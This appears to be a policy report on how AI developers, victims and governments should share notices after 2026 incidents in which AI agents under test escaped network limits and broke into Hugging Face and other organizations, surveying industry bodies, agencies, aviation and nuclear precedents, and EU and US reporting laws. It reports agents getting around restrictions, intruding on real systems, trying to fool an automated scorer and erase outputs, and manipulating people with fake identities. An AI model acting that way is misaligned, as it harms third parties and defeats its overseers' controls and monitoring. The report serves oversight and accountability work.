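Hugging Face also had trouble using AI for its investigation. It first gave its attack logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. It says that it finished in hours what would usually take days, and that neither the attack data nor the credentials left its systems.

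The Record pointed out that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without this analysis. The analysis probably helped, because Hugging Face used it to extract indicators and list the affected credentials, and both kinds of evidence connected the two investigations on July 20. OpenAI announced on July 21, eight days after the break-in ended, that it had given Hugging Face special access to its models. The access could still help Hugging Face improve its defenses.

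Frustration over the blocked requests led Nvidia to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to Platformer. The alliance's more than 40 members promised to share open security tools. Hugging Face advised defenders to test a model they can run on their own infrastructure before they need it, and did not ask developers to remove their safety measures. The advice is good for a company with its own machines and AI engineers, but few clinics could follow it.

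Developers could approve forensic firms, ISACs and national cybersecurity agencies for special access before an incident. A clinic that called one of them would not have to apply for access itself. Organizations without such a partner would need an emergency desk that could verify them within an hour or two. The access should cover reading logs, explaining malicious code and writing detection rules, but not developing new attacks on other people's systems. It should end when the investigation does.

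A victim that uses a hosted model to investigate may be sending its evidence to the company that caused the break-in. Hugging Face could have done this in July without knowing it. The developer should therefore promise in advance not to train on the data, keep it longer than necessary or show it to staff who handle legal claims. Some victims will still prefer an outside partner that runs an open-weight model, and the developer could pay for that instead.

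### Terms to settle before anyone needs them

An organization in the middle of an incident is in a poor position to negotiate. Developers should publish standard terms that apply to every victim, so that a small company doesn't have to hire a lawyer before it can see its own logs.

The developer and the victim will probably disagree first about publication. In the Australian documents, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A victim may need time to fix a flaw or warn its customers, but other organizations may be in danger while it prepares. Neither side should be able to veto publication, but each should give the other a day's notice and a chance to correct errors before publishing its own facts. The developer should not name the victim without permission unless that is the only way to warn others, as it might be for a widely used platform.

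In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI announced its own rules for disclosing misaligned behavior, along with six reports. The framework is voluntary, but a victim needs terms that the developer can't change halfway through an incident, including a right to have its own corrections published with a date.

Developers must not make their help conditional on the victim keeping the incident secret. Hugging Face's public post prompted OpenAI to get in touch on July 17 and warned customers to replace their access tokens. A promise of secrecy could have prevented both. Nor should a victim have to give up its legal claims in return for logs, repairs or access to models, because in the first week it can't know what those claims are worth. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*),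 so its lawyers have an obvious reason to want victims to give up their claims. The two sides can negotiate a settlement after the urgent work is finished. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has made its help conditional on secrecy or on giving up claims.

If the developer's own test caused the break-in, the developer should pay for the forensic work. The victim should choose the firm and receive its findings first. The developer can pay without admitting liability and recover some of the money from an evaluation vendor afterward, but the victim shouldn't have to wait while the developer and vendor argue over who left a connection open. If a basic investigation costs $50,000, paying for one at each of the first 100 organizations that OpenAI notified would cost $5 million, about as much as ten days of computing for its log review. The total would probably be lower because many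 of the notices did not involve a break-in. A large intrusion would cost far more than $50,000 to investigate, so the payment terms should allow for that.

When a customer misused the model, it is less clear that the developer should pay for everything. But the developer should still give the victim the relevant logs and access to its models, which the victim can't get elsewhere.

If a small organization has no security staff, the developer should offer a call in plain language and pay for a technician to replace the credentials and check the affected machines. The developer should also provide a signed account of what happened for the organization's insurer and customers. Someone should call again a month later, because a stolen password the organization overlooked may still work.

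## Choosing who runs the channel

Someone has to run the channel for these notices and requests. This host would check that a victim controls the system it asks about, forward the question to every developer, and keep a list of contacts who can be reached on weekends. It would also notice when two developers report the same fault. An industry association, an ISAC, a government agency or a neutral third party could do this work. These hosts differ in how much companies trust them, how fast they act, whether they can reach victims, how independent they are, and what legal protection companies get for sharing information with them.

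### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry association already exists: the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections. The agreement covers three categories of information, and the July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

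| Category | What it covers | Does the July break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) | Only if members treat the agents' behavior as a flaw in the model |
| Threats | Attempts to get into frontier models or manipulate them | No, because the models were the intruders |
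| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking and autonomy | Probably |

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them improve their models and systems. The update doesn't say how many reports members exchanged, how quickly, or what they changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how active the channel is.

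As of June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's six members did not include SpaceX's AI division, any Chinese developer, evaluation vendors such as Irregular, or Hugging Face. The February update described a planned trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The plan did not include victims, and the forum's rules would make it hard to help them, because the nine permitted uses for shared information do not include a member warning an outside organization that another member's agent has entered its systems.

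There is little public evidence of what the FMF did about the July incidents. As of September 10, its list of publications included a brief on AI agents and biological tools, dated July 31, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, but nothing on the break-ins. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November the FMF proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, similar to the scores the software industry gives security flaws. A jailbreak requires a person trying to make the model misbehave, and no such person was behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

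The channel is confidential, so members may have warned each other without the public knowing. But Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public disclosure, and there is no public sign that Anthropic and Meta, both members, used the FMF to share information about their shared problem at Irregular.

Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told Congress in June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, because trusted relationships work faster than institutions built from scratch (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The point about speed is fair, given that six companies needed about a year to agree on what they could tell each other. But the trusted relationships are between developers, and a hospital has no such relationship to build on.

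Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a second industry body by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), an account of reporting by The Information. The Standards Authority would set standards for reporting incidents, testing models and certifying auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, which can fine or expel firms and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their plan has no government supervisor, because a draft executive order that would have provided one did not get enough support inside the administration. Nobody has said what the new body could do to a member that didn't report an incident. If it could impose a real penalty, it would fix the main weakness of a voluntary body.

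### An AI-ISAC without a start date

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House cyber director's office to set up an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among the departments and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel a need for a parallel group later, but the FMF's channel had by then been running for almost a year.

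Some of the AI-ISAC's intended work has since gone to another group. In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open models, which the FMF mostly lacks. It aims to stop attackers from exploiting the vulnerabilities and to save defenders from duplicating work, but it was not set up to tell a bank that a developer's agent had been inside its network. There is no public sign that the AI-ISAC itself has opened.

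The main advantage of an ISAC would be that it could pass warnings through the health and banking ISACs to their members. But an AI-ISAC that admitted both developers and infrastructure operators would put a company whose agent had broken into another company's systems in the same group as the victim, whose lawyers might be preparing a claim. Developers would probably share little beyond indicators with such a group, unless it had a separate subgroup for explanations of what went wrong.

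### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

Until 2025, companies that ran critical infrastructure could also talk to the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which dated from 2006. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that give federal agencies collective advice to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains that CIPAC let councils of companies and officials exchange information and agree on recommendations without following those rules. This legal exemption was CIPAC's main value, since it let a power company, for example, describe a weakness in its network privately.

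DHS canceled CIPAC in March 2025. A Federal Register notice of July 1, 2026 established its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), ANCHOR-CI consists of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through the director of CISA. Smart Cities Dive reports that the department's filing lists infrastructure operators, government officials and organizations directly responsible for security as members. Andersen had said in February that the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to operators who had no clear place in the old one.

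Critics say ANCHOR-CI lacks legal cover equivalent to CIPAC's. The difference matters for candid talk with officials, but neither framework could do much about the negligence claims and antitrust suits that most worry a developer's lawyers, because a department can't grant immunity from them by issuing a notice. A company speaking in an ANCHOR-CI meeting still relies mainly on CISA 2015 for that protection.

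ANCHOR-CI could give AI developers a council of their own, where they might agree with hospitals and utilities on standard terms for notices. But it is an advisory body, and a company that finds an intruder needs a duty officer it can reach at any hour.

### Reporting to an agency

A government agency can reach almost anyone, including foreign governments, and can follow up when a company doesn't answer. Governments have also been victims of incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

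The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force announced that month, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A day later, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices, including channels for reporting incidents and near misses to them. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside. This standard is close to a boundary trigger and would have covered OpenAI's warnings in May and June.

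The weak point of Michael's process is trust. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's message to developers: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Michael has also threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. A developer that reports an embarrassing incident through his process would be giving the details to an official who has said publicly how he might punish the company. The threat may push developers to send a first notice, because staying silent becomes more dangerous, but it is less likely to make them say frankly which warnings their staff ignored.

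The task force also has no authority from Congress (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its demand for immediate disclosure creates no statutory duty. Its public plans leave out CISA, the civilian agency that has worked with utilities for years. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller 2026) reports experts' warnings that without CISA, the task force could stumble in working with infrastructure operators. Leaving CISA out is bad for victims because the defense department knows less than CISA about whom to call at a water utility.

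By mid-November the task force had a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. It had discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents but had not adopted a rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### The US and UK institutes

Government AI institutes look like a better fit, because they employ people who understand the models and most have no power to punish developers. Many developers already have voluntary channels to the US institute, which sits in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A developer might tell technical staff something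 that it would not tell the President's advisers, and if it can't be sure who will read a report, it will leave that information out.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a different problem, which is that its own tests will sometimes cause incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. To its credit, the institute published a report on the incident. But if it also ran the channel, a victim would have to complain to the organization responsible. An institute that hosts a channel needs an outside body to handle cases involving its own tests.

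A US agency would also struggle to get reports from Moonshot or other Chinese developers, and American developers would be as reluctant to report to Beijing. A small country that trades with both sides may be a more plausible go-between than either. In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore suggested that countries test a voluntary system for telling each other about AI failures and near misses. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says the pilot would start with shared categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but nobody has set a timetable.

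### How pilots came to report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

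The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program for reporting hazards in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA had expertise in flight and no power over pilots. The FAA still pays for most of the system, but it doesn't see who wrote the reports.

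A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. Expert analysts read it and may call the writer with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns a dated receipt and puts the account in a public database. If the account describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer.

The receipt is valuable because the FAA waives penalties for pilots who send a report within ten days of an event or of learning about it. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a regulation, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the license. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct showing that the person is unqualified, and it isn't available to someone with another violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities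 without removing the names.

An AI reporting system copied from ASRS would protect reports of near misses but not break-ins. The sighting of an agent on the internet in May would qualify, but the intrusion at Hugging Face would count as an accident. ASRS also protects individuals, so under a similar system, a developer's engineer who had advised letting a test continue could report that decision to an outside body even if the employer preferred not to discuss it.

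Pilots clearly use NASA's reporting system, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The system's effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The number of voluntary reports also depends on how willing people are to write them, as well as on how often things go wrong.

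Reporting can't prevent accidents unless someone acts on the reports. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and commercial planes had come close to each other there, 85 of them with very little separation. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

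AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA. METR and Redwood Research have the expertise, but they reviewed the July incident at OpenAI's invitation and on terms it had agreed to. A neutral host would need money that no developer could withdraw and enough technical staff to understand a report without asking a rival developer to explain it.

An AI incident channel would also have much less to offer in exchange for a report. The FAA can waive a suspension because it issues the licenses. No US federal agency licenses AI developers or their engineers, so an agency that copied the ten-day rule would have few penalties to waive. Removing names would also protect an engineer on a team of twelve much less than it protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

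### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The companies that run US nuclear plants own and fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so it isn't a neutral third party, although people often group it with ASRS. It differs from the FMF mainly in its authority over its member companies.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to inspect each US nuclear plant closely. Some of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know the signs of a tired control-room crew. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives see them at a private annual meeting, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums. The inspectors also check whether the plant has acted on the lessons that INPO circulates from mishaps elsewhere.

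This pressure can work slowly, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, but with little effect until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board of directors that the company's leaders were not fixing the problem, and the top executives left soon afterward.

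The industry's record since then is good. US reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, largely because they had fewer and shorter shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but stricter regulation and competition in electricity markets also contributed. But INPO and the regulator both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

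INPO voluntarily gave the regulator some of its reports on mishaps, and an advocacy group requested copies under public-records law. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them because INPO would not normally have released such material to the public. The ruling helped keep candid reports coming, but it also meant that people living near a plant could not read them.

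The inspections are the part worth copying for AI. An inspector at OpenAI in June could have asked what on-call staff do when they see an agent outside its limits, and whether anyone records it where the next team will find it. A developer that expects such questions has a reason to keep better records before anything goes wrong. But US nuclear operators don't compete much on reactor design, so they could lend each other inspectors without revealing future products. AI developers would need inspectors with no ties to a rival.

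### A board for the worst cases

None of these hosts normally explains a single major incident to the public. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this for cyberattacks from 2022 until DHS closed it in January 2025. Its members were government officials and experts from companies, and it published three reviews, on the Log4j software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and a break-in at Microsoft.

The Microsoft review is the best argument for such a board. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed first and told Microsoft. After a review of almost eight months, the board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft published a probable explanation for the key's theft in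 September 2023, admitted to the board in November that this was inaccurate, and didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

OpenAI's July break-in has had no comparable review. A board could have examined what Wijk and colleagues could not, including the sighting in May, Irregular's contracts and Meta's timeline. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's rules, under which OpenAI notified the authorities, don't require such investigations.

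The board had weaknesses that a successor should avoid. It had no power to demand documents, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Some of its members worked for companies that competed with the ones under review. DHS could also end it at will, and in January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, while the board was investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusions. A board created by statute would have been harder to close during an investigation.

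### Dividing the work

| Host | Trust among developers | Speed | Reach to victims | Independence | Legal cover in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | High among members | Fast between members | Very poor | Low | CISA 2015, including its antitrust exemption |
| AI-ISAC | Untested | Fast for indicators | Good where victims belong to an ISAC | Depends on who pays | The same |
| Government agency | Low at present | Uneven | Best | Independent of developers but not of politicians | Keeps legal privilege intact, but prosecutors may use some reports |
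| Neutral third party | Potentially high | Slower, if experts read each report | Needs partners | High if its funding is secure | CISA 2015 for indicators, and little for explanations without a new waiver |

No single host does well in every column, and the jobs are different enough to separate.

The developer should warn victims directly, with the national cybersecurity agency and the ISACs helping to find the right person to contact. Sending warnings through a host would only delay them. Warning victims is the most urgent job, and the developer has the most to lose from doing it, so an agency should receive a copy of each notice and call the victim itself if nobody has confirmed receipt.

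Matching requests should go through a small, neutral desk that serves every developer, including those outside the FMF, and records who answered. An AI-ISAC could run it if victims could use it without joining. With only a few major developers, a public list of email addresses could be an alternative at almost no cost. The list would work for Hugging Face, but less well for a clinic whose staff don't know what a hostname is, and nobody would notice if a developer stopped replying.

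The FMF is the natural host for lessons about causes. Its members already have an agreement, and engineers will tell other engineers things they wouldn't tell an official. It should admit evaluation vendors and more developers, and change the permitted uses of shared information so that a member can have a victim warned. The strongest argument against the FMF comes from the summer of 2026, when its members had the most important lessons in the field to share and outsiders could see no sign that they shared them through the channel. Competitors can also tacitly agree not to discuss some lessons. An outside reviewer with access to the exchanges could report each year on how many there were and how long they took, without revealing their contents.

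Reports of near misses and employees' own mistakes should go to a neutral body modeled on ASRS. However, reporters would be easy to identify and, until a regulator has penalties to waive, would be taking a risk for no personal benefit. The body might work better if it included evaluation vendors, universities and companies that deploy agents from the start, as well as the frontier developers, because individual reporters would be harder to identify in a larger group.

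A statutory board should review the few worst cases each year. Critics would say that eight months is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks, and that witnesses will say less if plaintiffs can quote them. Both objections are reasons to have the board work alongside a faster channel, but someone still needs to be able to ask developers questions they would rather not answer.

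One drawback of this division is that, in the first hours of an incident, a developer might have to inform a victim, an agency, a matching desk and its fellow FMF members while its engineers are still trying to stop the agent. The hosts should accept the first notice in a common format, so that one duty officer can send the same notice to all of them at once.

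## Fitting the channel to legal reporting duties

The duty officer who sends the first notice also has to know whether any law requires a report, to whom, and by when. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents, but only California's and the EU's were in force in July 2026. The state laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so an AI agent can take over another company's servers without triggering a reporting duty under any of them.

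### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
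- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

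The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions almost word for word but shortens the deadline. The Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines. It also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention.

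| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
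| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Annual summary must leave out trade secrets and security details | Officials must protect confidential information |
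| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Only the Attorney General can enforce | Up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois deadlines come from Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and the state's confidentiality rule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In California and New York, the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report. Even for a large company, California's maximum fine is about what OpenAI spends on two days of computing for its log review.

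### Which incidents would have counted

The table below applies both definitions to the incidents of 2026, as if every law had already been in force. The last column also assumes that the AI Act covers tests, which lawyers dispute.

| Incident | State laws | EU definition, as the code reads it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission, late May | Only if they deceived OpenAI | Probably not |
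| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents use accounts on four other services, July | Arguable, as part of the same event | Probably, as part of the same event |
| Claude models break into three organizations | Probably not | Probably, at least where the model reached a database |
| Meta's model alters another company's systems | Probably not | Probably |
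| Kimi K3 reaches the internet during a test | No | No |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | Probably not | Probably not, without an effect in the EU |

Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so in California it could be reportable only as deception of the developer. There is a case for that, since the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs for the same purpose. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because this test was designed to measure skill at exploiting software flaws. But getting around a network restriction is not necessarily deceptive, and a scorer may not count as "monitoring". OpenAI would also have to conclude that the behavior showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe,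 and the law gives no test for that. The developer makes this judgment first, and since reports are exempt from public-records requests, outsiders can't easily check whether it filed one.

The Anthropic incidents fit the state definitions even less well. The models had been told that they had no internet access and mostly took their targets for simulations, so they were not deceiving Anthropic or defeating a control. Break-ins at three real organizations can therefore fall outside the definitions if the model believes it is in a simulation, even though a model's lie to its monitor may be reportable when nobody outside is affected.

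The EU code handles intrusions better. Its reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic until July 29 to report its three incidents. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it would have a stronger argument for applying only the Act's definition. Altering another company's systems would meet that definition if it seriously harmed property or, for example, exposed personal data in breach of EU law.

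None of these definitions reliably covers the sighting in late May, the most useful early warning of the summer, but a different state duty might. In California and New York, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Their published safety frameworks must also address models that circumvent oversight. An honest summary for the second quarter could have mentioned agents getting around OpenAI's network restrictions, but it would have arrived too late to help Hugging Face. The duty also applies only to assessments, so a team that never assessed what it saw would have had nothing to summarize.

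### Whether EU law reaches tests before release

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. All the break-ins happened during tests, so the Act might not apply to them at all.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as having been put into service. A Commission official took the opposite view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the EU AI Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

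The text gives each side some support. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment. An agent on the live internet may sound like such testing, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended a trial of that kind. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that developers must have advanced models evaluated before placing them on the EU market, a duty that has to begin before release. Scannell could answer that the duty binds only a company that goes on to release the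 model.

Whether the Act covers an incident may depend on the model. The exemption seems strongest for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory and weakest for a version of a model already on sale in Europe. If a single test uses both, the Act might cover only part of a break-in. Even on the Commission's reading, the Act doesn't cover an escape that has no effect on the EU market. Developers shouldn't wait for a court to settle this before agreeing on rules for incidents in tests.

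### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. On October 9, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents. The same day, Virkkunen said Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, in Dublin, she announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use.

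OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged the documents insufficient. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. It also wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organizations based in the EU.

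Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the European Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. One possible charge is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. No authority has found that either company broke the law.

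A developer's lawyer could easily read this as a warning against being open about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic published the fullest accounts of their own incidents, and they are the two companies facing formal investigations. Meta confirmed its break-in only after a news site had reported it, and press reports do not name it as a target of those investigations. The US Federal Trade Commission has also reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to search its own test records, and other developers may now doubt that a similar search is worthwhile.

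On the other reading, a regulator's questions make a company's account more credible. The outside reviewers at OpenAI worked within limits that OpenAI had set, but the AI Office can demand more. Its procedural rules, which took effect on August 10, cover technical access to models and the appointment of independent experts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company that knows the office may check its account has a reason to get it right the first time. Developers would also have little reason to prevent incidents if nobody ever faced consequences for them.

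Both effects are probably real, and it is too early to measure either. Which is stronger depends on whether a company that comes forward ends up better off than one that gets caught. Under EU data-protection law, authorities setting a fine must consider how they learned of the violation and whether the company itself notified them. The AI Act has the same rule for fines on most other companies it covers. For developers of general-purpose models, however, it requires the Commission to take commitments under the code of practice into account but doesn't mention whether the developer came forward. The Commission could announce that it will reduce fines for prompt and complete disclosure and increase them for concealment. Without such a policy, the lawyers who approve disclosures will find the deterrent reading more convincing, because they can see which companies are under investigation but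 not which ones kept quiet.

### What victims have to report

Affected organizations have deadlines of their own, and these often begin when they hear from the developer.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Covered companies in critical infrastructure | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that a serious incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | The agency CISA |
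| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Organizations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | National data-protection authority; also the people concerned, if the risk is high |
| NIS2, the network-security directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within about a month | National cybersecurity response team or authority |
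| Securities rules (US) | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Investors, in a public filing |

CIRCIA's reporting duty does not apply until a final rule takes effect. The agency CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalizing it, and moved its target to May 2026. An organization should check the rule's status before planning around the 72-hour reporting deadline. Listed companies can delay their public filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

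Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. If the intrusion put Europeans' personal data at risk, the 72-hour data-protection deadline would have fallen around July 16, while the company still thought an outside attacker was responsible. Of the organizations in Anthropic's tests, the two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so their 72 hours could hardly have started before Anthropic told them on July 27.

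A vague notice from a developer can therefore do some harm, because it may start the victim's reporting deadline without giving the victim anything to report. Data-protection authorities ask for the type of breach, the approximate number of people and records concerned, the likely consequences and the steps taken in response. The developer may be able to determine the first two from its logs better than the victim can from its own. If an agent read several hundred rows of a hospital database, the developer should send the hospital the row count and column names with the first notice, or explain that it is still working them out. The law lets the hospital supply information in phases too.

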